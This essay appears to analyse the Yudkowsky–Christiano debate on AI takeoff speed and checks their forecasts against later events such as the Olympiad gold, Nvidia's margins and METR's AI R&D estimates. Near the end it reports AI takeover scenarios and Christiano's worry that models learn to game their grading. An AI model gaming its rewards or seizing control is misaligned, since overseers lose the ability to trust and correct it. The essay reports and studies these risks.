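The series has the same form as the one in Yudkowsky's argument about Moore's law, but Christiano disagreed about where it starts. He asked why AI would overtake human researchers only once it could double AI's abilities in ten seconds, rather than when it could do so in about a year, the time the researchers took.

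*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a later model of the same kind, in which AI does 1% of the work of building new AI, then perhaps 5%, then 50%, and finally all of it. Even if this share rises smoothly, research can speed up sharply near the end. If AI does its part instantly, so that the human part sets the pace, research goes twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times as fast at 90% and a hundred times as fast at 99%. How abrupt takeoff is then depends heavily on how long it takes to automate the last few per cent.

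Christiano's forecast also assumes that companies will spend trillions of dollars on AI, so that competitors will already have found the easy improvements and nobody can leap far ahead. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research for reasons unrelated to its capabilities, and then one day became willing.

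Christiano said that he would extrapolate trends everywhere, and that this works extraordinarily well compared with other kinds of forecasting. He also had a theory of what keeps the trends smooth and when they would break, which is what Yudkowsky had demanded of Hanson, so the dispute is not simply between deep knowledge and trend-fitting.

Yudkowsky's best objection was to the assumption about investment. He argued that important inventions often come from the edge of a large field, where few people are spending money. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, for example, accounted for a tiny part of the world's spending on transport. He granted that advanced AI might come from an area of heavy investment, but asked how Christiano could be sure of that in advance. Christiano replied that such inventions start out weak. The aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, and by then building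 aeroplanes had become an industry. He regarded the atomic bomb as the most extreme plausible case, and even that took years and tens of billions of dollars.

### Cotra's restatement

Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, noticed that Yudkowsky and Christiano were not far apart on how long takeoff might last. Yudkowsky thought it could take anywhere from two hours to a couple of years, and Christiano expected roughly the latter. They also agreed that an AI able to take off in two hours would come after one able to do it in two years. They disagreed about whether the gap between these systems would be more than two years. If it is, the slower takeoff will finish first, and the faster system will arrive in a world that has already changed.

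Christiano made the same point with other numbers. He argued that if a system could take off in a day, then years earlier another system could have done it in a month, and that one would already have taken off. He roughly guessed that the time needed for takeoff halves every year. At that rate, it would fall from a month to a day in about five years, and from two years to two hours in about thirteen.

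Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 would never take off, even with a billion times as long to think, so he did not accept that the time an AI needs to take off falls steadily from some huge starting value. Christiano agreed about GPT-3, though he thought the minimum level needed was probably not hard to reach. Cotra then restated the disagreement as being about how long the first systems that could take off at all would need. On her account, Yudkowsky expects that time to be short, while Christiano expects it to be long and to keep falling from there. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

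This is a better question than whether progress is continuous, because both men could agree that the underlying curve is smooth and still answer this one differently. The threshold example cannot settle it, because a reaction just above the threshold grows very slowly, and on that example alone the first finite time would be long. Yudkowsky needs another reason to think that AI will pass quickly from just above the threshold to far above it, and he finds it mainly in human evolution.

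### Apes and humans

Yudkowsky estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans, but they have had far less than 10% of our effect on the world. He took this as evidence that a mind can be close to a human's in design and still achieve far less.

Christiano answered that natural selection had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the passing on of culture. Simple changes might have made them much better at all three, but there was little selection pressure for those changes. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage of development, so they should not miss such large gains. Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products for years before realizing it needs a sales department, then goes from selling almost nothing to selling millions overnight.

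Yudkowsky replied that evolution had not selected humans for building nuclear power plants either, yet brains shaped by chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be good enough to build them. Natural selection adds only a limited number of genes, so some fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must greatly widen what it can do. A comment in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* accepts that such changes probably existed, and says the question is whether human developers would fail to find them. Christiano expected developers to find general intelligence early, while their systems were still weaker than humans. Yudkowsky thought this very plausible, but saw no reason why it should then take years to reach something dangerous.

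Cotra asked what would follow if humans differed from chimpanzees mostly in brain size. Yudkowsky said this would affect his view of takeoff, but he argued against the premise. He noted that elephant brains weigh three or four times as much as ours, and that a larger brain is a relatively small burden for a large animal. If size were enough, he argued, dinosaurs should have become intelligent first. Christiano thought this showed only that primates had better brains than dinosaurs. He argued that chimpanzees were already exceptionally clever, so the important innovations probably came well before humans split from them.

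Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky had argued for an innovation somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, not between chimpanzees and humans. He agreed that his model did not require the later one in the same way, though he still expected many changes to how the brain worked in that period. This weakens the example, because if the main innovation came early and a long period of growth followed, human evolution looks more like Christiano's picture of AI.

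Ngo offered his own causal explanation in a document later that month. He argued that chimpanzees have considerable general intelligence, but that it is not aimed at learning economically valuable skills. They can't pass on knowledge accurately enough for it to build up, so evolution never strongly rewarded the ability to use accumulated knowledge. AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so later systems should not get a sudden boost from gaining access to it. Yudkowsky had criticised Kurzweil for extending a curve without modelling its causes, and Ngo thought Yudkowsky was now doing the same with the jump from apes to humans.

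Yudkowsky answered that he never sounds confident unless he thinks he has a more detailed picture of the causes than the other person. But he would not list what existing AI lacked, because a correct list might help someone build dangerous AI. This may be a responsible choice, but it leaves other people with only the example to judge, which is a single case with several explanations. It shows that a small change can sometimes bring a very wide range of abilities, but not that AI will go through such a change late and quickly. Yudkowsky himself allowed that the usual way of training AI passes through intermediate abilities somewhat more gradually than evolution did.

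### The case of Go

Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued about a recent example, the Go programs built by Google's laboratory DeepMind. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game in 2016, and a successor, AlphaZero, was far stronger. Christiano measured the jump in Elo points, a rating scale on which a player 200 points ahead should win about three games in four. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the system of 2012, a gain that would have taken 16 years at that rate but took about five, putting it 11 years ahead of the trend.

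Christiano then corrected the figure, which brought the lead down to between seven and nine years. AlphaZero used more computing power during play, which accounted for at least two years, and programs that play against themselves tend to exaggerate differences near the top of the scale. He later settled on ten years as his best guess. He had started the conversation with an estimate of about five, so he moved towards Yudkowsky after looking more closely at the numbers.

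Christiano still expected jumps to become rarer in AI as spending grew. He argued that they are common where there has been little effort, and that few people had worked seriously on Go before DeepMind brought in a large team. Yudkowsky thought people were making a surprise look normal in hindsight. He did not remember anyone in the field announcing a year before AlphaGo that they were about to beat the professionals. He also suspected someone had picked a measure of progress that made the result look predictable, though Christiano said his graph of Go progress dated from 2014.

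The writer Gwern, whom Alexander quotes, made the related point that the older search method had stalled and the trend continued only because a new method replaced it. On this view, a long smooth trend is made of separate advances that each level off, and the trend does not guarantee that the next advance will come.

Christiano claimed that jumps in progress shrink as investment grows, not that progress is always smooth. Go shows that measured progress can jump, but a single game that had attracted little investment cannot test his claim. Go also doesn't show that general intelligence arrives suddenly, because AlphaZero became superhuman at board games without becoming able to do much else.

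### Who gets credit for a surprise?

Yudkowsky had written that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, surprised people who accepted Hanson's arguments. Christiano objected that nobody can claim credit for other people's surprise unless they made a prediction beforehand. Ngo had asked for advance predictions to test the theory of minds, whereas Christiano was challenging a claim about Yudkowsky's record. Christiano offered to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky chose. He said that if their methods agreed about everything before the end of the world, neither could have the better track record.

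Yudkowsky replied that he did not know much about the period before the end, and that claiming to know anything about the future was daring enough. In 2015 he could not have said that Go would break its trend, only that something would, so he would have to bet on a large collection of trends. He would use the same methods as any good forecaster for ordinary short-term questions. He offered one weak prediction, that the time AI takes to go from barely managing a narrow task to surpassing the best humans would keep getting shorter.

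Yudkowsky also complained that trend lines "permit anything", since someone can always draw one afterwards that ends where events did. This is a good reason to write down trend forecasts in advance, but the same goes for forecasts from deep theories. Christiano had offered to write his down, and said that any way of counting upward breaks would give them something to bet on. A forecaster who expects more upward breaks than other people do can be right without knowing where they will come, but has to say roughly how many to expect. It was reasonable for Yudkowsky to remain uncertain about particular trends, but not to count each break as a success for his theory.

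### A sound argument about the wrong stage

One surprise had counted against Yudkowsky's view. In their conversation of 14 September, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed why Yudkowsky had so emphasised recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement makes the next one easier. Yudkowsky admitted that developers had found another way to get powerful systems first, by training them on thousands of specialised chips. In 2008 he had concentrated on his strongest answer to Hanson and missed a more boring way that Hanson could be wrong.

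Yudkowsky did not think this refuted the argument. He said he had always meant self-improvement to explain how AI would go far beyond human level, not how it would reach that level. He distinguished a wrong argument about the correct subject from "a correct argument about the wrong subject matter". He compared his mistake to that of a company that worries about serving a million users but fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build the product. The company's analysis of serving a million users may still have been correct.

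Ngo replied that the second kind becomes a wrong argument if it rests on the unstated assumption that nothing else will happen first to make it less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed and said that people should learn to state such assumptions aloud. Ngo inferred that if someone had told them in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, they should have become less confident that self-improvement was the key to understanding advanced AI, even without knowing what the revolution would be. He applied the same reasoning to Yudkowsky's argument that highly capable AI will be dangerously consequentialist.

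Yudkowsky said he already allowed for surprises and thought people should prepare for them, but that expecting a particular surprise to bring particular benefits was like counting on winning the lottery. He also held that a sufficiently capable AI would still improve itself explosively if people lost control of it. That may be true, but Christiano's forecast is mostly about the years before that point, when other systems may already have changed who does the research, how much they spend, and what they can do to keep control.

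## How have the forecasts of both sides turned out?

Yudkowsky and Christiano never agreed on the long list of bets that Christiano wanted, but their conversations contain many guesses that can be checked against later events. Most are about when AI would reach some level or how smoothly it would get there, and very few are about takeoff itself. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that Christiano expects steady growth while Yudkowsky expects steady growth until everyone suddenly dies, so the two scenarios look alike until the end.

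### Self-driving cars and translation

Yudkowsky's forecast about self-driving cars was weaker than retellings suggest. In September 2021, he and Christiano discussed an imagined company whose AI ends the world. Yudkowsky said the same technology could produce a true self-driving car, which regulators would have approved a few years after the world ended. But he said that if the world lasted another ten years, people might see self-driving cars by then, since that was long enough for many countries to approve them.

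At the time, Google's sister company Waymo had already been selling driverless rides in part of Phoenix for almost a year. It opened its service to the general public in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, and by the spring of 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week. So driverless transport became a business without the world ending first. People can't buy Waymo's robotaxis, though, and the company took years to get from a working car to a large service, much as Yudkowsky would have expected. Waymo's growth counts against a strong version of his claim that regulators will keep useful AI out of the economy, but it is not evidence about how abruptly AI will improve.

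When Christiano and Yudkowsky talked again that November, Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that Tesla would have full self-driving in 2024. If it didn't, he gave a 10% chance that Waymo would be operating in about half of the big US cities. He had put both below 50%, and neither happened, but Yudkowsky gave no figures to compare with his.

They also discussed machine translation. Christiano expected good real-time translation by 2024 from what he called a boring method, training a big language model and then refining it on translations. He thought Google would probably have a large lead. Yudkowsky argued that GPT-3 must already understand language well enough to translate well, if somebody could work out how to use that knowledge. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated live spoken translation with a general-purpose model. Both men were right about the technology. Yudkowsky reached his conclusion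 by reasoning about what was inside the system, which he rarely did for a near-term question.

### Trillions of dollars

Christiano expected companies to be spending trillions on AI research and hardware, and probably earning trillions in revenue, before AI transformed the world. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought the economy rejected small improvements and rewarded only inventions clever enough to get around the bureaucracy, as Bitcoin had. In a discussion with Christiano and colleagues a week later, he said that single AI projects costing more than $50 billion would begin to suggest that the world was a little more like Christiano's model. He thought spending of $10 trillion was perhaps 20 times as likely under Christiano's model as under his own.

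The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), counts $100 billion in combined annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026. Early that year, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors they planned about $500 billion in total capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centers for AI. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a project planned to cost $500 billion over four years.

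Revenue is still well short of trillions, so what Yudkowsky called prohibited has not fully happened. But investment has moved a long way towards it, and Stargate's planned investment is ten times his $50 billion mark. Christiano's forecast has done better so far. This supports a premise of Christiano's view of takeoff, that AI will be a crowded and well-funded industry, but it doesn't show that his conclusion follows. Yudkowsky had already answered that even if a trillion dollars went into AI research, the decisive system could come from a prototype outside the main effort.

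### Nvidia's markup

Christiano believed that Nvidia was selling its AI chips at about ten times their cost, and that competitors would reduce its lead. "Nvidia can't maintain that markup," he said, and offered to bet that shares in the chip manufacturer TSMC would do better than Nvidia's. He had lost a similar bet the year before, when his semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia's rose 70%.

He would have lost again. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, rose from about 65% in the financial year that ended in January 2022 to 75% three years later. This means that it went from selling its products for just under three times their direct cost, on average, to four times. Between September 2021 and the end of 2025, its share price rose about eightfold, while TSMC's rose about two and a half times.

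Yudkowsky made no counterprediction, so he gets no credit for Christiano's miss. The miss still matters more to takeoff than a bad stock tip normally would, because Christiano thinks heavy investment closes gaps and will keep anyone from leaping far ahead in AI. Yudkowsky had remarked that Nvidia's position seemed to contradict this. Nvidia kept a large lead for years in one of the most lucrative markets in the world. Christiano named no date, so competitors may yet catch up, but they have been much slower than he expected.

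### Coding tools and small steps

Christiano's main short-term forecast was that AI would become useful in small steps. "Crappy coding assistants" would come first, then slightly better ones, and they would greatly speed up programming before anything more dramatic happened. He loosely suggested that revenue from tools like Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding model, would soon reach a level below $10 million a year and then double annually.

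Christiano's curve, starting from $10 million in 2022, gives $80 million in 2025. Late that year Anthropic announced that its coding tool, Claude Code, had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue six months after its general release. That one product was earning about twelve times the curve's figure for the whole category. Growing from $10 million to $1 billion in three years requires revenue to double about every five and a half months.

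Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two years would surprise him much. He thought he might bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's curve, and he would have won. If he had to bet on a big jump in income, he said, he would choose a lightly regulated industry such as coding, which was a good choice. But a forecast that allows for both stagnation and a leap is hard to get wrong. Christiano, for his part, was right that the tools would start out weak and that people would see them improve.

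Christiano has the better record on the smoothness of the technology itself. In November 2021 Yudkowsky thought he had found a counterexample in EfficientZero, a program that had learned to play Atari games from 100,000 frames. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, had used 200 million, or 2,000 times as many. Yudkowsky wrote that this, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" for present-day AI. But MuZero had apparently reached a higher standard, and Gwern estimated that its most efficient version would need only about four times as much data as EfficientZero to match it. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought improvements of about four times and two times, so another factor of four was not unusual. DeepMind then published similar results, and Yudkowsky conceded that Christiano had won "a Bayes point".

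*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure closer to practical work. METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long a task each AI model could complete with a 50% success rate. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. The doubling was fairly steady over those six years, as Christiano's view predicts.

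Yudkowsky can accept METR's graph and still expect a sudden upheaval. In his summary of the debate, Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, but going from 66 to 200 at the same rate changes society completely. METR's graph shows how quickly AI is improving at certain tasks, but it doesn't show when that improvement becomes dangerous.

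### The Olympiad bet

The one formal bet concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal, under the usual time limits, in any contest from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

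DeepMind's systems came within a point of gold in 2024. Just before the next contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no AI had yet reached a gold-medal score but that the baseline was already high. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems for 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. Christiano later confirmed that he had lost. Neither model solved the sixth and hardest problem, so his other forecast held up.

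To see how far this should shift belief between the two forecasters, divide the probability that one gave to the outcome by the probability that the other gave:

Gold: 0.16 / 0.08 = 2

No gold: 0.84 / 0.92 ≈ 0.91

Someone who had trusted both men equally would now favor Yudkowsky by 2 to 1, up from 50% to 67%. Someone who had favored Christiano by 3 to 1 would still favor him by 3 to 2. This factor of two is one bit of evidence, the credit Christiano had promised Yudkowsky. Without a gold, Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit.

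Even an update of one bit, a factor of two, is probably too much. One commenter proposed a factor of 1.05, since neither man had put much effort into the question, and Christiano agreed that a factor of two was unreasonable as a general rule. Both men had expected the AI to fail. Another commenter gave it a 30% chance of success and beat Yudkowsky by nearly as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano, but could offer no reason beyond a feeling that the problem would be easier than most people thought. That result doesn't show that the commenter had a deeper theory of intelligence than either man.

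Bets like this are also a slow way to learn. Suppose Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right. On average, the bet would then favor him by only a twentieth of a bit:

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05

At that rate it would take nearly 90 independent bets to make one forecaster 20 times as credible as the other.

Christiano explained in advance why the result would provide little evidence about takeoff. There was almost no trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in machine theorem proving, and it had little economic value, so the bet couldn't test his belief that progress is smooth in crowded and important fields. But he wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit progress more than the slow scaling of models does. That shift implies that he thought a gold was about 2.3 times as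 likely if a hard takeoff was coming as if one wasn't. His reason for the shift is weakened by the fact that the gold came a year after a near miss, from language models in which companies were already investing heavily.

Yudkowsky's other weak prediction was that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a task to beating the best humans. This has also held up well in mathematics. In 2021 the best language models solved fewer than one in ten problems on MATH, a set of school competition problems that Cotra had suggested for a bet. Four years later AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Comparable progress in chess and Go took decades. But Christiano had also predicted that going from the level of an average high-school student to that of an Olympiad medalist would take years rather than decades. Yudkowsky had worried at the time that each of them would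 end up saying the result was what he had expected.

### Biological anchors

Cotra had made the best-known attempt to forecast the timing of advanced AI from trends. Her 2020 draft report estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, using comparisons such as the computation performed by a human brain in a lifetime or by evolution. She then estimated when someone could afford that much computation, with a median of about 2050.

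Yudkowsky argued in "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines" (2021) that brains and computers use resources so differently that we can learn almost nothing about when AI will arrive by comparing them. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody could have predicted AI's arrival by asking when computers would have 20 watts to run on. That September, he had made a similar complaint to Cotra and Christiano about the roboticist Hans Moravec's forecasts. In a 1988 book, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough computing power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 home computer to have it by 2030. Yudkowsky thought Moravec had been right about the hardware but wrong about AI because he had left out the algorithms. Christiano thought Moravec's real forecast for AI was around 2030, which could make him one of the most accurate forecasters of his time. The book contains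 both dates, and Yudkowsky objected that people choose between them in hindsight.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation where Cotra worked, replied that he used her framework to set rough bounds on the date, not to pinpoint it. This defense is reasonable, but it gives up some of the precision that made the report attractive. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that an AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the economy.

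Yudkowsky, who had called 30 years a relatively long timeline, was closer on the direction of the error. But his objection did not include a better date, and Cotra's assumption that much more computation would bring much more capable AI has held up well. None of this shows whether takeoff will be gradual or sudden, since either kind could start early or late.

Other forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, made the largest errors. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

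If forecasters keep missing in the same direction, that favors Yudkowsky's general expectation of upward surprises. But he had told Christiano that he would defer to superforecasters on ordinary short-term questions, so he would have missed too. A forecaster's error also doesn't show that a trend broke, since some of these people may have expected a steep curve to flatten when it continued.

### AI that speeds up AI research

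The most relevant evidence on takeoff comes from inside Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

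Yudkowsky's 2008 argument about Moore's law allows for such a change, because machines now do part of the work that used to determine the pace. His later statements also allow for a modest beginning. In November 2021 he described a gear that engages slowly at first, while humans are still pushing, and later turns quickly by itself. He contrasted this with turning a dial up by 50%, which makes everything happen 50% faster.

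Christiano's model also allows for the speed-up. He said in 2021 that AI would at some point make the whole field of AI research twice as fast, and that the next doubling might take only another six months. METR's estimate resembles the first doubling but falls short of it, because it covers only one company and one kind of task. It also fits Christiano's claim that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it. Yudkowsky had said he would not be surprised if a dangerous prototype appeared before AI had automated large parts of AI research. He didn't rule out what METR found, but Christiano predicted it more clearly.

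A single doubling of speed can't show whether progress will now level off, slow down or keep accelerating. One of Wiblin's guests argues that today's self-improvement differs from the kind Yudkowsky pictured and probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he considers an explosion credible enough to start preparing for it now. The time until the next doubling will be more informative than the first doubling was, because Christiano's model at least suggests how long it should take.

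### What the two men say now

In the fictional scenario of Yudkowsky's most recent long statement, his 2025 book with Soares, one training run makes a company's AI much more capable almost overnight, but the AI then takes far longer than a few hours to gain control of the world. A slower takeover would not refute the book's main claim, which is that superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky had said much the same in 2021, when he granted Christiano several years of rapid economic growth for the sake of argument but said that everyone would still die.

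Christiano now sounds much more alarmed, and his view of the timing has evidently changed a great deal. In early 2022 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 25%. In November 2026 he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported that month. He was worried that training rewards models for getting high scores, not for actually helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

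These new dates don't show that Christiano has come to accept Yudkowsky's view of takeoff. He said in 2021 that the danger of AI with the wrong goals was almost entirely separate from the speed of takeoff, and models could learn to game their grading during years of smooth progress. But the new dates make it harder for a takeoff to meet his old definition of slow, which requires a four-year doubling of world output, or growth of about 19% a year. Output is still growing far more slowly than that. A takeover by 2029 would probably come before any such doubling was complete, and whether the takeoff then counted as slow would depend on how fast the economy grew under the AI's control. When Yudkowsky asked him in 2021 what would happen to his forecast if the upheaval came in 2025 instead of 2055, Christiano said that some of its important assumptions would have failed and that he wouldn't have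 much confidence in it.
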